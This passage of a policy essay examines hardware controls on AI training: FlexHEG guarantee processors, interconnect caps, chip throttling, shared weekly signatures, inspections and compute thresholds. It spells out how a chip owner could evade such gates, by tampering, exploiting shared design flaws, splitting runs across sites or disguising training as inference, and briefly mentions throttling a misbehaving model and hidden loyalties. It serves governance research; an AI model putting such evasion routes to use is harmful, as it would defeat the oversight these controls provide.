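FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is an attempt to let hardware block one kind of work and allow the rest. The idea came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) develops it into a possible design with three main parts.

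The central part is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through. An interlock prevents the AI chip from carrying out any instruction that the guarantee processor hasn't permitted. Both processors sit in a sealed enclosure with sensors. If somebody tries to cut it open, the device erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

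The third part is encryption on the links between chips, so that each guarantee processor can trust what the others send. The designers estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power if Nvidia added no special hardware.

The guarantee processors need those links because no single chip does enough of the work to show how large a training run is. Each guarantee processor would attach a receipt to every intermediate result that states how much computation went into it. If three chips use 2, 3 and 5 units of computation on their parts of a result, the receipt for the combined result shows 10. The receipts accumulate from the random starting weights to the finished model, and the guarantee processors can reduce them to a single claim, such as "less than 10^26 FLOP", without revealing anything else about the run.

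With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the run in the worked example would have to stop after about 29 days. The guarantee processors would not combine the next set of corrections to the weights, but the same chips could still serve customers. Unlike a plain licence, which meters each chip, this scheme meters the model. The lab couldn't get around the limit by restarting from a checkpoint or moving to another FlexHEG cluster, because the checkpoint's receipt would still show the earlier work.

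Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a wider set of checks. With suitable rules, the devices could refuse:

- to continue a large run if the lab skipped a required test, or if the model scored above a set level on a test of dangerous abilities;
- to train on data from outside a collection that auditors had already examined, which they would recognise by its digital fingerprint;
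- to release a trained model's weights except in encrypted form, for use on approved chips with certain safeguards in place;
- to start a large new run without the approval of several states.

The restriction on weights is valuable against insiders because it also covers a finished model, so an executive who wanted a private copy without safeguards would have nowhere to run it. The approval rule comes closest to an outside veto. The proposal is intended for governments, but the same mechanism could presumably require signatures from a lab's board and its auditor.

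### What the inspector would miss

A guarantee processor can enforce only rules that can be stated precisely in terms of the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for security holes. The search is the same whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them, so the hardware can't distinguish the two uses.

Hidden loyalty raises a similar problem. The 2025 report suggests that FlexHEG might be able to verify that a lab trained its model to follow a particular published set of principles, but it calls the method an open problem. Here, as for a cloud operator, matching fingerprints wouldn't rule out a hidden loyalty, since the auditors might have approved harmful data by mistake.

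The compute count can also be too low. If a lab uses one model to write training data for another, the receipt for the new model might leave out the computation that produced the data. The FlexHEG paper says this problem can probably be solved.

### Changing the rules later

Nobody can write rules in 2026 that will still suit the models of 2030, so owners would have to be able to update the rules on their FlexHEG devices. Under k-of-n approval, a device accepts new rules only if at least k of n named parties have signed them. The right values of k and n depend on whom one trusts with the veto. Petrie and colleagues propose that devices install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. Otherwise, an owner who disliked a new rule could ignore it.

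Compulsory updates could also be used to impose ever harsher rules. The 2024 design therefore lets any chip return permanently to a simple set of baseline rules, such as a limit on cluster size. A lab that rejected an update could still use its chips for smaller jobs. Dalrymple had originally also wanted rules restricting what future rules could contain, so that no later update could add surveillance. The 2025 report concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions.

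FlexHEG can also work without giving anyone a veto. A lab could use the guarantee processors only to prove facts about its training to outsiders, without any rules that block training. A fixed rule, such as an absolute limit of 10^26 FLOP, doesn't let anyone judge a particular run, because the limit is the same whoever is training the model and whatever it is for. To give someone a veto, the limit would have to be a default that a keyholder could raise for approved runs, and the 2024 design allows for licences of this kind.

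### Capping the links between chips

A simpler way to separate training from other uses is to limit how many chips can work together, because a group of chips that serves customers can be much smaller than a frontier training cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes two ways to set such a limit.

In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a pod of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only very slowly with anything outside. An adjustable cap instead gives each chip a cryptographic identity. Chips check one another's identities before exchanging data, and each can do so with only a limited number of others. A regulator or other trusted party can raise or lower that limit.

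With a cap of 1,000 chips, the run in the worked example would take about 40 years. The lab could still use all 100,000 chips, in a hundred separate groups, to answer customers or run small experiments. To train a frontier model, it would have to ask the keyholder to raise the cap. Unlike a plain licence, the cap would therefore let the keyholder decide on a frontier run before it started, without disrupting most of the lab's ordinary business.

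The cap limits only the size of the group, so the owner of an approved cluster could use it to train any model. It also works only as long as training needs fast connections, and researchers are getting better at training over slow ones, which would weaken any cap. A lab might split the work between supposedly separate pods and have each send the others only its averaged corrections to the model. A lab that managed to tamper with a few chips could also use them to connect the rest, whereas to defeat a licence it would have to tamper with every chip. Fixed sets also need a way to replace chips, because chips in large clusters break regularly.

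### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) presents a design for chips that an outside authority could slow down by degrees. It is mainly intended for cases where an AI model misbehaves while it is running. The slowdown is meant to match the strength of the suspicion, because a complete shutdown seems excessive when nobody is sure that anything is wrong.

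The proposed circuits would restrict the chip's access to data if it had no licence. An AI chip keeps the data it is about to use in small, fast stores close to its processors, and spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of them. The circuits would shrink one of these stores, delay its responses, make it respond less often, or reduce the number of simultaneous requests to another. Software on the chip would have no access to the controls, so neither an AI model nor a user could switch them off with code.

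The researchers tested the idea in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. They measured the two stages of inference separately: prefill, in which a model processes the user's text, and decode, in which it writes the answer piece by piece. The table shows how much each stage slowed at the most severe setting tested, an eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay.

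| Control | Prefill slows by | Decode slows by |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache (a store shared by the whole chip) | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous requests to shared memory (a store inside each core) | 63% | 17% |

No single control slows both stages severely, so an authority would need to combine controls to restrain a model as a whole. The controls for prefill took between about 5,000 and 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect. The paper gives the longer time as roughly 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds. Either delay is negligible compared with the length of a training run. Each control needs very little extra circuitry, around 10,000 one-bit storage elements or fewer.

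Ma and colleagues also ran six programs unrelated to language models, such as graphics and scientific simulation. Most slowed down far less than the AI work, although one simulation slowed badly when they restricted shared memory. When they switched off some of the chip's cores instead, nearly everything slowed down. The memory controls can therefore target AI work to some degree, which a plain licence can't do.

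These results don't include training, however, so they don't show how much the controls would slow it. The prefill controls would probably have some effect, because training, like prefill, processes large batches of text at once. If they also cut training speed by 80%, the 145-day run would take 725 days. The same controls would slow responses to the lab's customers, since answering them involves prefill.

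Throttling appeals to a gatekeeper because the penalty can be proportionate to the evidence. If a keyholder took 50 days to investigate a suspicion, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, an innocent lab would lose 50 days of training under a full stop but 25 at half speed. A guilty lab would gain 25 days' worth of training at half speed, so throttling suits weak suspicions better than strong ones. The design doesn't specify who would send the order to slow down, only that the chip must be able to verify it cryptographically. A lapsed licence could equally trigger the slowdown.

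### One signature for every chip in the world

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a much blunter proposal in his 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if each of three international bodies sent a signature every week. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

The main difference from Petrie's licences is that the signatures would be the same for every device. The three bodies couldn't authorise one machine without authorising all of them, or switch off one lab's machines and leave its rivals' running. Buterin wanted a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous too quickly.

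The 145-day run would need 21 of these weekly approvals, so the keyholders would have many chances to stop it. But to stop a suspicious run at one company, they would have to halt every other company's training and the AI services that hospitals, banks and governments use. They would be unlikely to do that over a missing auditor's report. Because the keyholders can't halt one company alone, it is very difficult for them to play favourites, but the arrangement is also nearly useless for restraining a single chief executive.

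## Would a chip-level gate hold against the owner of the chips?

Engineers could probably build a chip-level gate strong enough to restrain a large company that owns its chips, but nobody has yet. A lab with its own cluster keeps the chips in its building for their whole life, so the gate has to withstand anything the lab tries in private. Inspections would make cheating much riskier, because the lab would have to tamper with tens of thousands of chips without its staff or the inspectors noticing. The chips already installed are a bigger problem because they have no gate.

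When a lab rents its machines, the outside company that owns them can already cut it off. Licences would therefore add the most outside control at sites like Colossus 2, where SpaceX owns both the lab and the cluster.

### How ready is the technology?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 proposed ways of controlling AI through its hardware. The four grades are based on technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that engineers use:

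- **Currently deployable** (levels 7 to 9): products or working prototypes exist.
- **Near-term** (levels 4 to 6): the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research.
- **Requires R&D** (levels 2 and 3): the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative** (level 1): nobody has a clear way to build it.

The table gives the grades that matter most for an outside veto.

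| Mechanism | Grade | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Currently deployable | Cloud operators already do it |
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable | No technical obstacle, but it takes a lot of labour |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term | Cheap, and the H100 already has suitable security features |
| Counting operations on the chip (metering) | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
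| Licences that the chip enforces | Requires R&D | Existing protections are too weak against a well-equipped owner |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D | New hardware takes years to design and to replace the old |
| Several parties' signatures before a training run | Speculative | No prototype, and no settled plan for keys or for a signatory who doesn't answer |

Inspection is ready to use and would work even at a lab that owns its machines, but an inspector can't stop a run without the legal power to do so. All the chip-level controls that could stop a run need more research. A rule that a lab's board and an independent auditor must both sign before a run starts would get the lowest readiness grade if the chips had to enforce it.

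Ansari considers off-switches well suited to an international treaty but poorly suited to domestic regulation, where cloud operators could run checks much sooner. This makes sense for labs that rent their compute, but Ansari acknowledges that those checks don't reach hardware outside the cloud.

The grades are Ansari's reading of published work, not a poll of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Chip makers may also have made progress that they haven't published.

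### One year or eight?

In 2024 Petrie thought existing chips with the right security features could support his firmware licence within a year. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, if work started now, a widespread gate would arrive between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

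The estimates differ mainly because they describe mechanisms with different levels of physical protection. A firmware update adds a check to a chip but doesn't change its physical protection. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for FlexHEG, set a far higher standard, requiring that there be no workable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently ruining the device. According to Ansari, the FlexHEG designers expect strong physical security to take several years and early versions to compromise on it.

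The delay matters because governments can insist on a gate in every new chip only while a few companies make nearly all of those chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade by about 2032 in the worst case and 2036 in the best.

A chip-level gate seems to need little silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), also by Petrie, proposes spreading thousands of tiny licence checks across a chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip can't work without. Ansari reports that each check would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand checks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 would be enough once designers add protection against physical attack, but checks four times as large would use only 2% of the chip's transistors.

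The design work may cost more than the silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches* warns that thousands of extra blocks could complicate a chip's physical design, and that a flaw in them could stop a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, identified a cheaper option. To enforce a licence, a chip maker could adapt the counters that already track the H100's operations. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed only for debugging.

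The main unknown for FlexHEG is how much the guarantee processor would slow down the chip beside it. The designers' estimate of 3% covers only encrypting the links between chips. Ansari found no published figure for the slowdown from passing everything else through the guarantee processor.

All these numbers come from designs on paper. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had fabricated Petrie's off-switch or a FlexHEG device, or tested one against physical attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against tampering, cost and lead time among the open questions.

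### Why possession weakens a lock

A gate on a chip in its owner's building can't rely on someone noticing the break-in, as most locks do. The owner can work in private for months, hire specialists, and ruin a few hundred chips while learning to defeat the gate, because the other chips are identical and the same method would work on them.

Today's chips aren't designed to resist a well-resourced owner. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that commercial security mechanisms don't usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The security features of Nvidia's H100, for example, are meant for clouds, where they keep customers who share machines from spying on one another. In a passage that Ansari quotes, the RAND researchers found that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

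A successful attack is much more serious if it works on many chips at once. If a lab could remove the gate only by hand, and each chip took a technician a full day, a hundred technicians would need 1,000 days for the 100,000 chips in the worked example, almost seven times the length of the training run. Ansari thinks altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. But an error in the design or firmware may be present in every chip, so a single discovery could unlock the whole cluster.

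Licences offer some protection against flaws in the gate. CNAS notes that they can force owners to keep their chips up to date, which lets the manufacturer fix flaws remotely. This works only if the manufacturer learns of a flaw before the owner exploits it, because once the owner has bypassed the gate, the chip no longer needs a licence.

### Seals and inspectors

A breakable gate is good enough if breaking it leaves marks that somebody will find. Ansari recommends this weaker standard, called tamper evidence, and compares it to International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which check that states have not diverted nuclear material.

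An inspector could learn a lot from a small sample. If a share f of the chips has been altered and the inspector examines n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the chips have been altered and an inspector examines 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 99.5%. If the inspector recognises only half of the altered chips, the chance is still 92%.

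A lab that altered only 1% of its chips would be more likely to escape detection, because an inspection of 50 chips would find an altered one only about 40% of the time. But even in a fleet of a million chips, 1% is 10,000, and those would take four years to complete the run in the worked example. A lab that wants a frontier model quickly has to alter so many chips that a modest inspection would probably find some.

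The inspectors would have to come often, since a run can finish in 145 days. They would also need a complete list of the lab's chips, or the lab could keep the altered ones in another building. Ansari rates a registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction as near-term.

Proving that a chip is intact is also much harder than visiting a data centre. Ansari cites researchers who think the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, are not yet feasible. A lab might accept losing 50 chips out of 100,000, but somebody would need the equipment and skill to examine them.

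### A lab is not a smuggler

Much of the work on chip security focuses on smugglers. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them to China. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while an investigation can take years, and by then there may be nobody left to punish.

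Google and SpaceX can't disappear like that. They have named directors, auditors, thousands of employees and property that a court can seize.

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary: commercial firms that want to avoid costs or reporting duties, well-funded private groups in countries with lax enforcement, and states. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with the commercial firms. A rogue frontier lab doesn't fit neatly into one category, because it has as much to lose as any company but its budget and engineers are closer to a state's.

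A gate might help most by restoring the need for human helpers, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear AI will remove. To remove the gates from 100,000 chips by hand, the chief executive would need something like those hundred technicians, and any of them could go to the board, an auditor or a journalist. Exploiting an error shared by every chip would take far fewer people, which is another reason to worry more about design errors than about removal by hand.

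Fear of punishment should deter an executive who expects to answer to the courts afterwards, but it is less likely to deter one who expects the finished model to put the company beyond the courts' reach. No penalty applies until a law requires the gate and forbids tampering with it.

### The chips already installed

Suppose that from a certain day every new chip has a perfect gate, and that owners never retire old chips. If total computing capacity grows g-fold each year, the ungated share of capacity after t years is g^−t.

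The table uses two annual growth rates. The first, 2.5-fold, is an assumption. The second, roughly 3.3-fold, comes from Epoch AI's finding that the capacity of the largest AI data centre doubles about every seven months. The world's total capacity may grow at a different rate.

| Years after gating starts | Ungated share at 2.5-fold growth | Ungated share at 3.3-fold growth | Ungated capacity, compared with the start |
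|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 9% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 3% | 100% |
| 4 | 2.6% | under 1% | 100% |

The last column matters because a training run needs a certain number of chips, regardless of their share of the world's total. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly notes that with FlexHEG, older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI was using the equivalent of 620,000 H100s, the fewest of the five big American labs. That is enough for six simultaneous runs like the worked example, and it would still be enough in 2030 if the owner kept those chips working.

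Old chips without the gate fall behind the frontier. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, all 620,000 of these chips working together would take 585 days to complete a frontier run that starts two years after gating begins, and about eight years for one that starts three years after. A gate on new chips would therefore cover most frontier runs within two or three years.

But a training run of today's size will become more dangerous over time, even if much larger runs exist by then. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) points out that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. So 100,000 of today's chips could train a better model in 2030 than in 2026. Those chips would be of little use to a group that wanted much stronger AI than anyone else had, but they might be enough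 for a group that needed only a capable model without safeguards.

The wait for the first gated chip could make the problem worse, because companies will go on filling data centres with ungated chips during the 18 months to four years that engineers spend on the design. If the ungated stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it would be between four and 39 times today's size by the time gating started.

Petrie's firmware update would be a big improvement because it could arrive sooner and also work on old chips. But the owner has to install it, and an owner who wants to avoid the gate won't. A chip maker could refuse to sell new chips to anyone who left old ones unlicensed, but like any ban on sales, this would do little against a lab that needs only one more run on its existing cluster.

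Old chips eventually break or become too expensive to run. At the 10% annual failure rate assumed earlier for a cluster without replacements, 59% of the chips would still work after five years. Companies often replace chips sooner, to free up space and electricity for better ones. A gate on new chips would give a few owners a reason to keep their old ones.

### When the lab designs the chip

Some companies that own AI chips also design them. Google designs the TPUs on which DeepMind trains, and OpenAI has designed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom's help.

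A chip's designer normally writes its firmware and decides what the chip will check. A lab that designs its own chips might not have to break the gate, because it could supply chips whose gate never worked properly. Ansari considers this kind of weakness, planted during design or manufacture, a more serious threat from states than physical tampering because it affects an entire production run.

Exempting in-house chips would leave out most of DeepMind's compute.

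Someone other than the chips' owner could supply the gate. Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for its guarantee processor, so that outsiders can examine how it works. A law could require every advanced AI chip to contain an approved design of this kind and forbid factories to make chips without it. TSMC would then enforce that requirement, but it would not approve or block particular training runs. Inspectors would still have to compare finished chips with the approved design, and the lab's engineers would know the rest of the chip better than the inspectors did.

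### Congress and the location of chips

American legislators are closer to requiring chips that report their location than chips that need permission to run. Eastland reports in the Business Standard that in early December 2026 the Chip Security Act won the last approval it needed to be included in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

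The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It is meant to help find smuggled chips, not switch them off, and it wouldn't affect a cluster in the United States.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a trusted server and time the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away:

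300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

An official could use servers in the right places to confirm that a chip is not in China without learning what it is computing. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. In 2024, CNAS thought country-level checks could be introduced immediately.

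In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put anything in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

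This is one legislator's account of a private conversation, and he supports the bill, but Nvidia's later conduct makes it more believable. Within weeks, the company announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland says can track where chips are for US government audits. Nvidia had introduced the software a year earlier as an optional tool.

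Location checks, like licences, can fail against a hostile owner. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft act didn't specify how to verify a chip's location if somebody had compromised its protected area, or what would happen to users who faked the signals. Location checks would still usefully supplement inspections if a law extended them to American clusters, because they could reveal that a lab had moved 100,000 chips to an undeclared building.

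Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would go further and introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. A licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. In a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he had already proposed time-limited chip licences, international cooperation on licensing, and circuits that prove a chip's location.

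In that talk, Foster presented the licences as a way to stop smuggling. His description of the new bill leaves open who would issue them and whether chips inside the United States would need them. If only exported chips needed a licence, Colossus 2 would be unaffected. If every advanced chip needed one, whoever issued the licences would have a say over the new clusters of every American lab.

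## What would a gate on training runs miss?

Even a gate that nobody could break would not stop an insider who already has a dangerous model and only wants to run it. It would often miss small amounts of further training, and any fixed limit on the size of a run would allow more capable models each year as labs learn to get the same result with less compute. It would work best against a group that needs a model well beyond the current frontier, because training one still takes most of a very large cluster.

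The case for the gate depends on four assumptions: a dangerous capability needs a new training run, the run is large, it happens in one identifiable place, and an observer can tell it apart from the lab's ordinary work.

### Running a model the lab already has

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few can then run it. Barnett adds that the weights of the top open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

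If one copy of a model needs eight chips, one percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would run about 2,200 copies, each of which could handle many requests at once. A chief executive could use them as a secret staff without the gatekeeper's approval.

Insiders can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model does enough work while answering.

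Insiders still have to train a model that lacks an ability altogether. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that extra inference is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks a model can already solve, but says that RL can also teach a model tasks that no amount of inference would let it do.

A lab's leaders may not have to train a model much to remove its safeguards. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites research showing that this can be easy and cheap when a model's weights are public, and a lab's leaders have the weights of its private models too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists one that would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s would take 29 days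 to reach that limit, and they make up less than 0.01% of OpenAI's compute.

### Where a lab's compute goes

Labs publish little about how they divide their compute, but several estimates appeared in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users. Tom's Hardware calculated a split for Anthropic from the company's IPO filing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of the research budget goes to the final runs that produce released models at OpenAI and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. All the figures in the table are shares of spending.

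| Company and period | Serving users | Research, training and internal use | Final training runs, as a share of research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Under half | Over half | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 34%, including free users | At least 66% | No estimate |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | No estimate | No estimate | 22.6% |
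| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | No estimate | No estimate | 12.3% |

If a lab spends half its compute on research and training, and final runs take 10% to 23% of that half, then final runs use about 5% to 11% of the lab's compute. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models take another 39% to 45%, and inference takes the rest. None of these sources separates pretraining from reinforcement learning. If the two cost the same, each would take 2% to 6%. This estimate is rough, partly because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

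A gate on final runs would therefore miss research that costs several times as much as the runs themselves. Forty percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, enough for seven simultaneous runs the size of the 100,000-chip run in the worked example. An insider could describe any of these runs as an experiment. Denain and Wu also point out that a competitor who learns what works can skip much of the exploration and copy a result for a fraction of the original cost. Insiders have the same advantage, since they already know what worked.

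Models have also improved without new pretraining runs. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from RL and other work after pretraining. A gatekeeper who examined only pretraining would have had no say over any of those models. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, so pretraining may contribute more to its gains over the next 18 months.

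### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, the model runs inference to generate its attempts at a task. During this step the chips do the same work as when they serve a customer, and the backward pass comes afterwards.

Writing also takes up much of the time. Learning from a piece of text takes about three times as many operations as writing it, once the backward pass is included. But chips work less efficiently when a model writes. Suppose they reach 5% of their peak speed while writing and 30% while learning. For every unit of forward computation, the time each part takes is proportional to:

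writing: 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20  
learning: 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10

Two thirds of the chip time would then look like inference, or 80% if the lab learned from only half the attempts. The efficiencies are assumptions, though Denain and Wu also assume that RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because so much of RL is inference.

Detectors can still look for weight updates, and the experiments on small machines described earlier suggest that they often find them. But Ansari warns in the survey of chip-level controls that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. That matters because many proposed regulations, as Rahman and Tajdari note, implicitly assume that somebody can reliably identify training.

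### What gating inference would cost

One response is to gate inference as well, and Barnett describes two ways to do it. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models.

Looking for forbidden work means examining what people ask. OpenAI has around a billion users, and some of their questions are about illnesses, lawsuits or trade secrets. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring each training run. A program could do most of the reading, but people would have to review the conversations it flagged. If it wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 each year, reviewers would read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people.

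Checking only which model is running is much less intrusive, but it wouldn't stop an executive from using an approved model for a bad purpose. It would also hold up legitimate research, because a lab's experiments constantly produce new models that nobody has approved.

The technology also works best when the company cooperates. *Beyond Training* grades 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but none of the 20 is adequate against an organisation that has a state's resources and runs the model itself. If the suspects are a lab's leaders, they control the systems that would do the monitoring.

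A narrower rule could cover only a lab's own heavy use of its models. For example, any internal project that used more than 1,000 chips for inference might need approval from the board and an outside auditor. The auditor would need records of how the lab divides its compute, which Anthropic does not disclose, and researchers would have to justify ordinary work to an outsider. A small group could still do a lot while staying under the limit. Even so, this rule would address the threat from insiders more directly than reading customers' questions would.

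### Why thresholds go out of date

A regulator can't test a model's abilities before it is trained, so a compute threshold uses planned compute as a proxy. The lab knows roughly how much compute it plans to use, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Runs below that threshold would escape the extra scrutiny entirely.

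Algorithmic progress weakens the connection between compute and capability. Better training methods let a lab reach the same level of ability with less compute. If the amount needed falls g-fold each year, a result that takes 5×10^26 FLOP today will take this much after t years:

5×10^26 ÷ g^t FLOP.

Seferis and Fist use a g of about 3, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table also includes 6 as an intermediate assumption.

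| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed for a 145-day run after two years | Time until the result takes less than 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7×10^26 | 5.6×10^25 | 11,100 | 18 months |
| 6-fold | 8.3×10^25 | 1.4×10^25 | 2,800 | 11 months |
| 60-fold | 8.3×10^24 | 1.4×10^23 | 28 | 5 months |

The rate in the last row is hard to believe as a lasting one, since it would let 28 chips do the work of 100,000. But even the slowest rate is a problem for a fixed threshold. Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, so with threefold yearly gains a lab could match it with about 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026.

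Public estimates may also lag behind what a leading lab can do, because labs keep some of their methods secret. If a lab found a way to train with a tenth of the compute, the gatekeeper might not know that the threshold was now ten times too high.

### Should the threshold rise or fall?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* says the threshold should rise over time so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. Barnett says it must fall as training becomes more efficient. The recommendations differ because they address different dangers.

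If the main fear is that a small group will have much stronger AI than everyone else, the threshold can rise with the frontier, because matching the best model of 2026 will give nobody a great advantage in 2029. But a model that can help design a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when better models appear, and neither does a model with a hidden loyalty running on a government's computers. The threshold has to fall to cover those cases.

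Lowering the compute threshold somewhat would give a gatekeeper a lot more work, but a manageable amount. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. Cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore roughly double the number of models to examine.

A much lower compute threshold would cover people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* specify thresholds. They would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the strictest would license or monitor training from 10^22 FLOP. Because 100 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about three days, that rule would cover fairly ordinary academic work. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold below the frontier the most cautious choice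 but warns of unnecessary regulatory burdens.

Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 FLOP threshold for pretraining and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. This would have covered the reasoning models that a pretraining threshold missed. But leading labs now give most of their models this kind of training, so in practice the lower threshold would apply to nearly everyone.

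A cumulative threshold would instead count all of a model's training, including that of the base model. A lab then couldn't avoid the gate by adding RL to an old model and counting only the new work. However, a base model that took 5×10^26 FLOP would already be over the limit, so every later adjustment would need approval, even one that took an afternoon. The gatekeeper could exempt small adjustments, but an insider may need only a small adjustment to remove a safeguard.

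### Training in more than one place

*Agora* (2026), which describes a way to train models over the internet, lists what ordinary large-scale training relies on: very fast links, chips of one type, and a stable pool of machines that a single operator owns. Even under these conditions, failures are common. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days.

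The need for a single site is already disappearing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that companies have trained several frontier models across multiple data centres, including Google's Gemini. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that companies could place smaller data centres wherever the grid has a few hundred megawatts to spare and run them as one cluster.

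A frontier run divided among several sites could still be detected. If a lab split the run in the worked example among ten sites, each would still have 10,000 chips and draw about 13 megawatts. But a gatekeeper who watched only one site would underestimate the run's size tenfold, and if the sites were in different countries, no single government could inspect them all.

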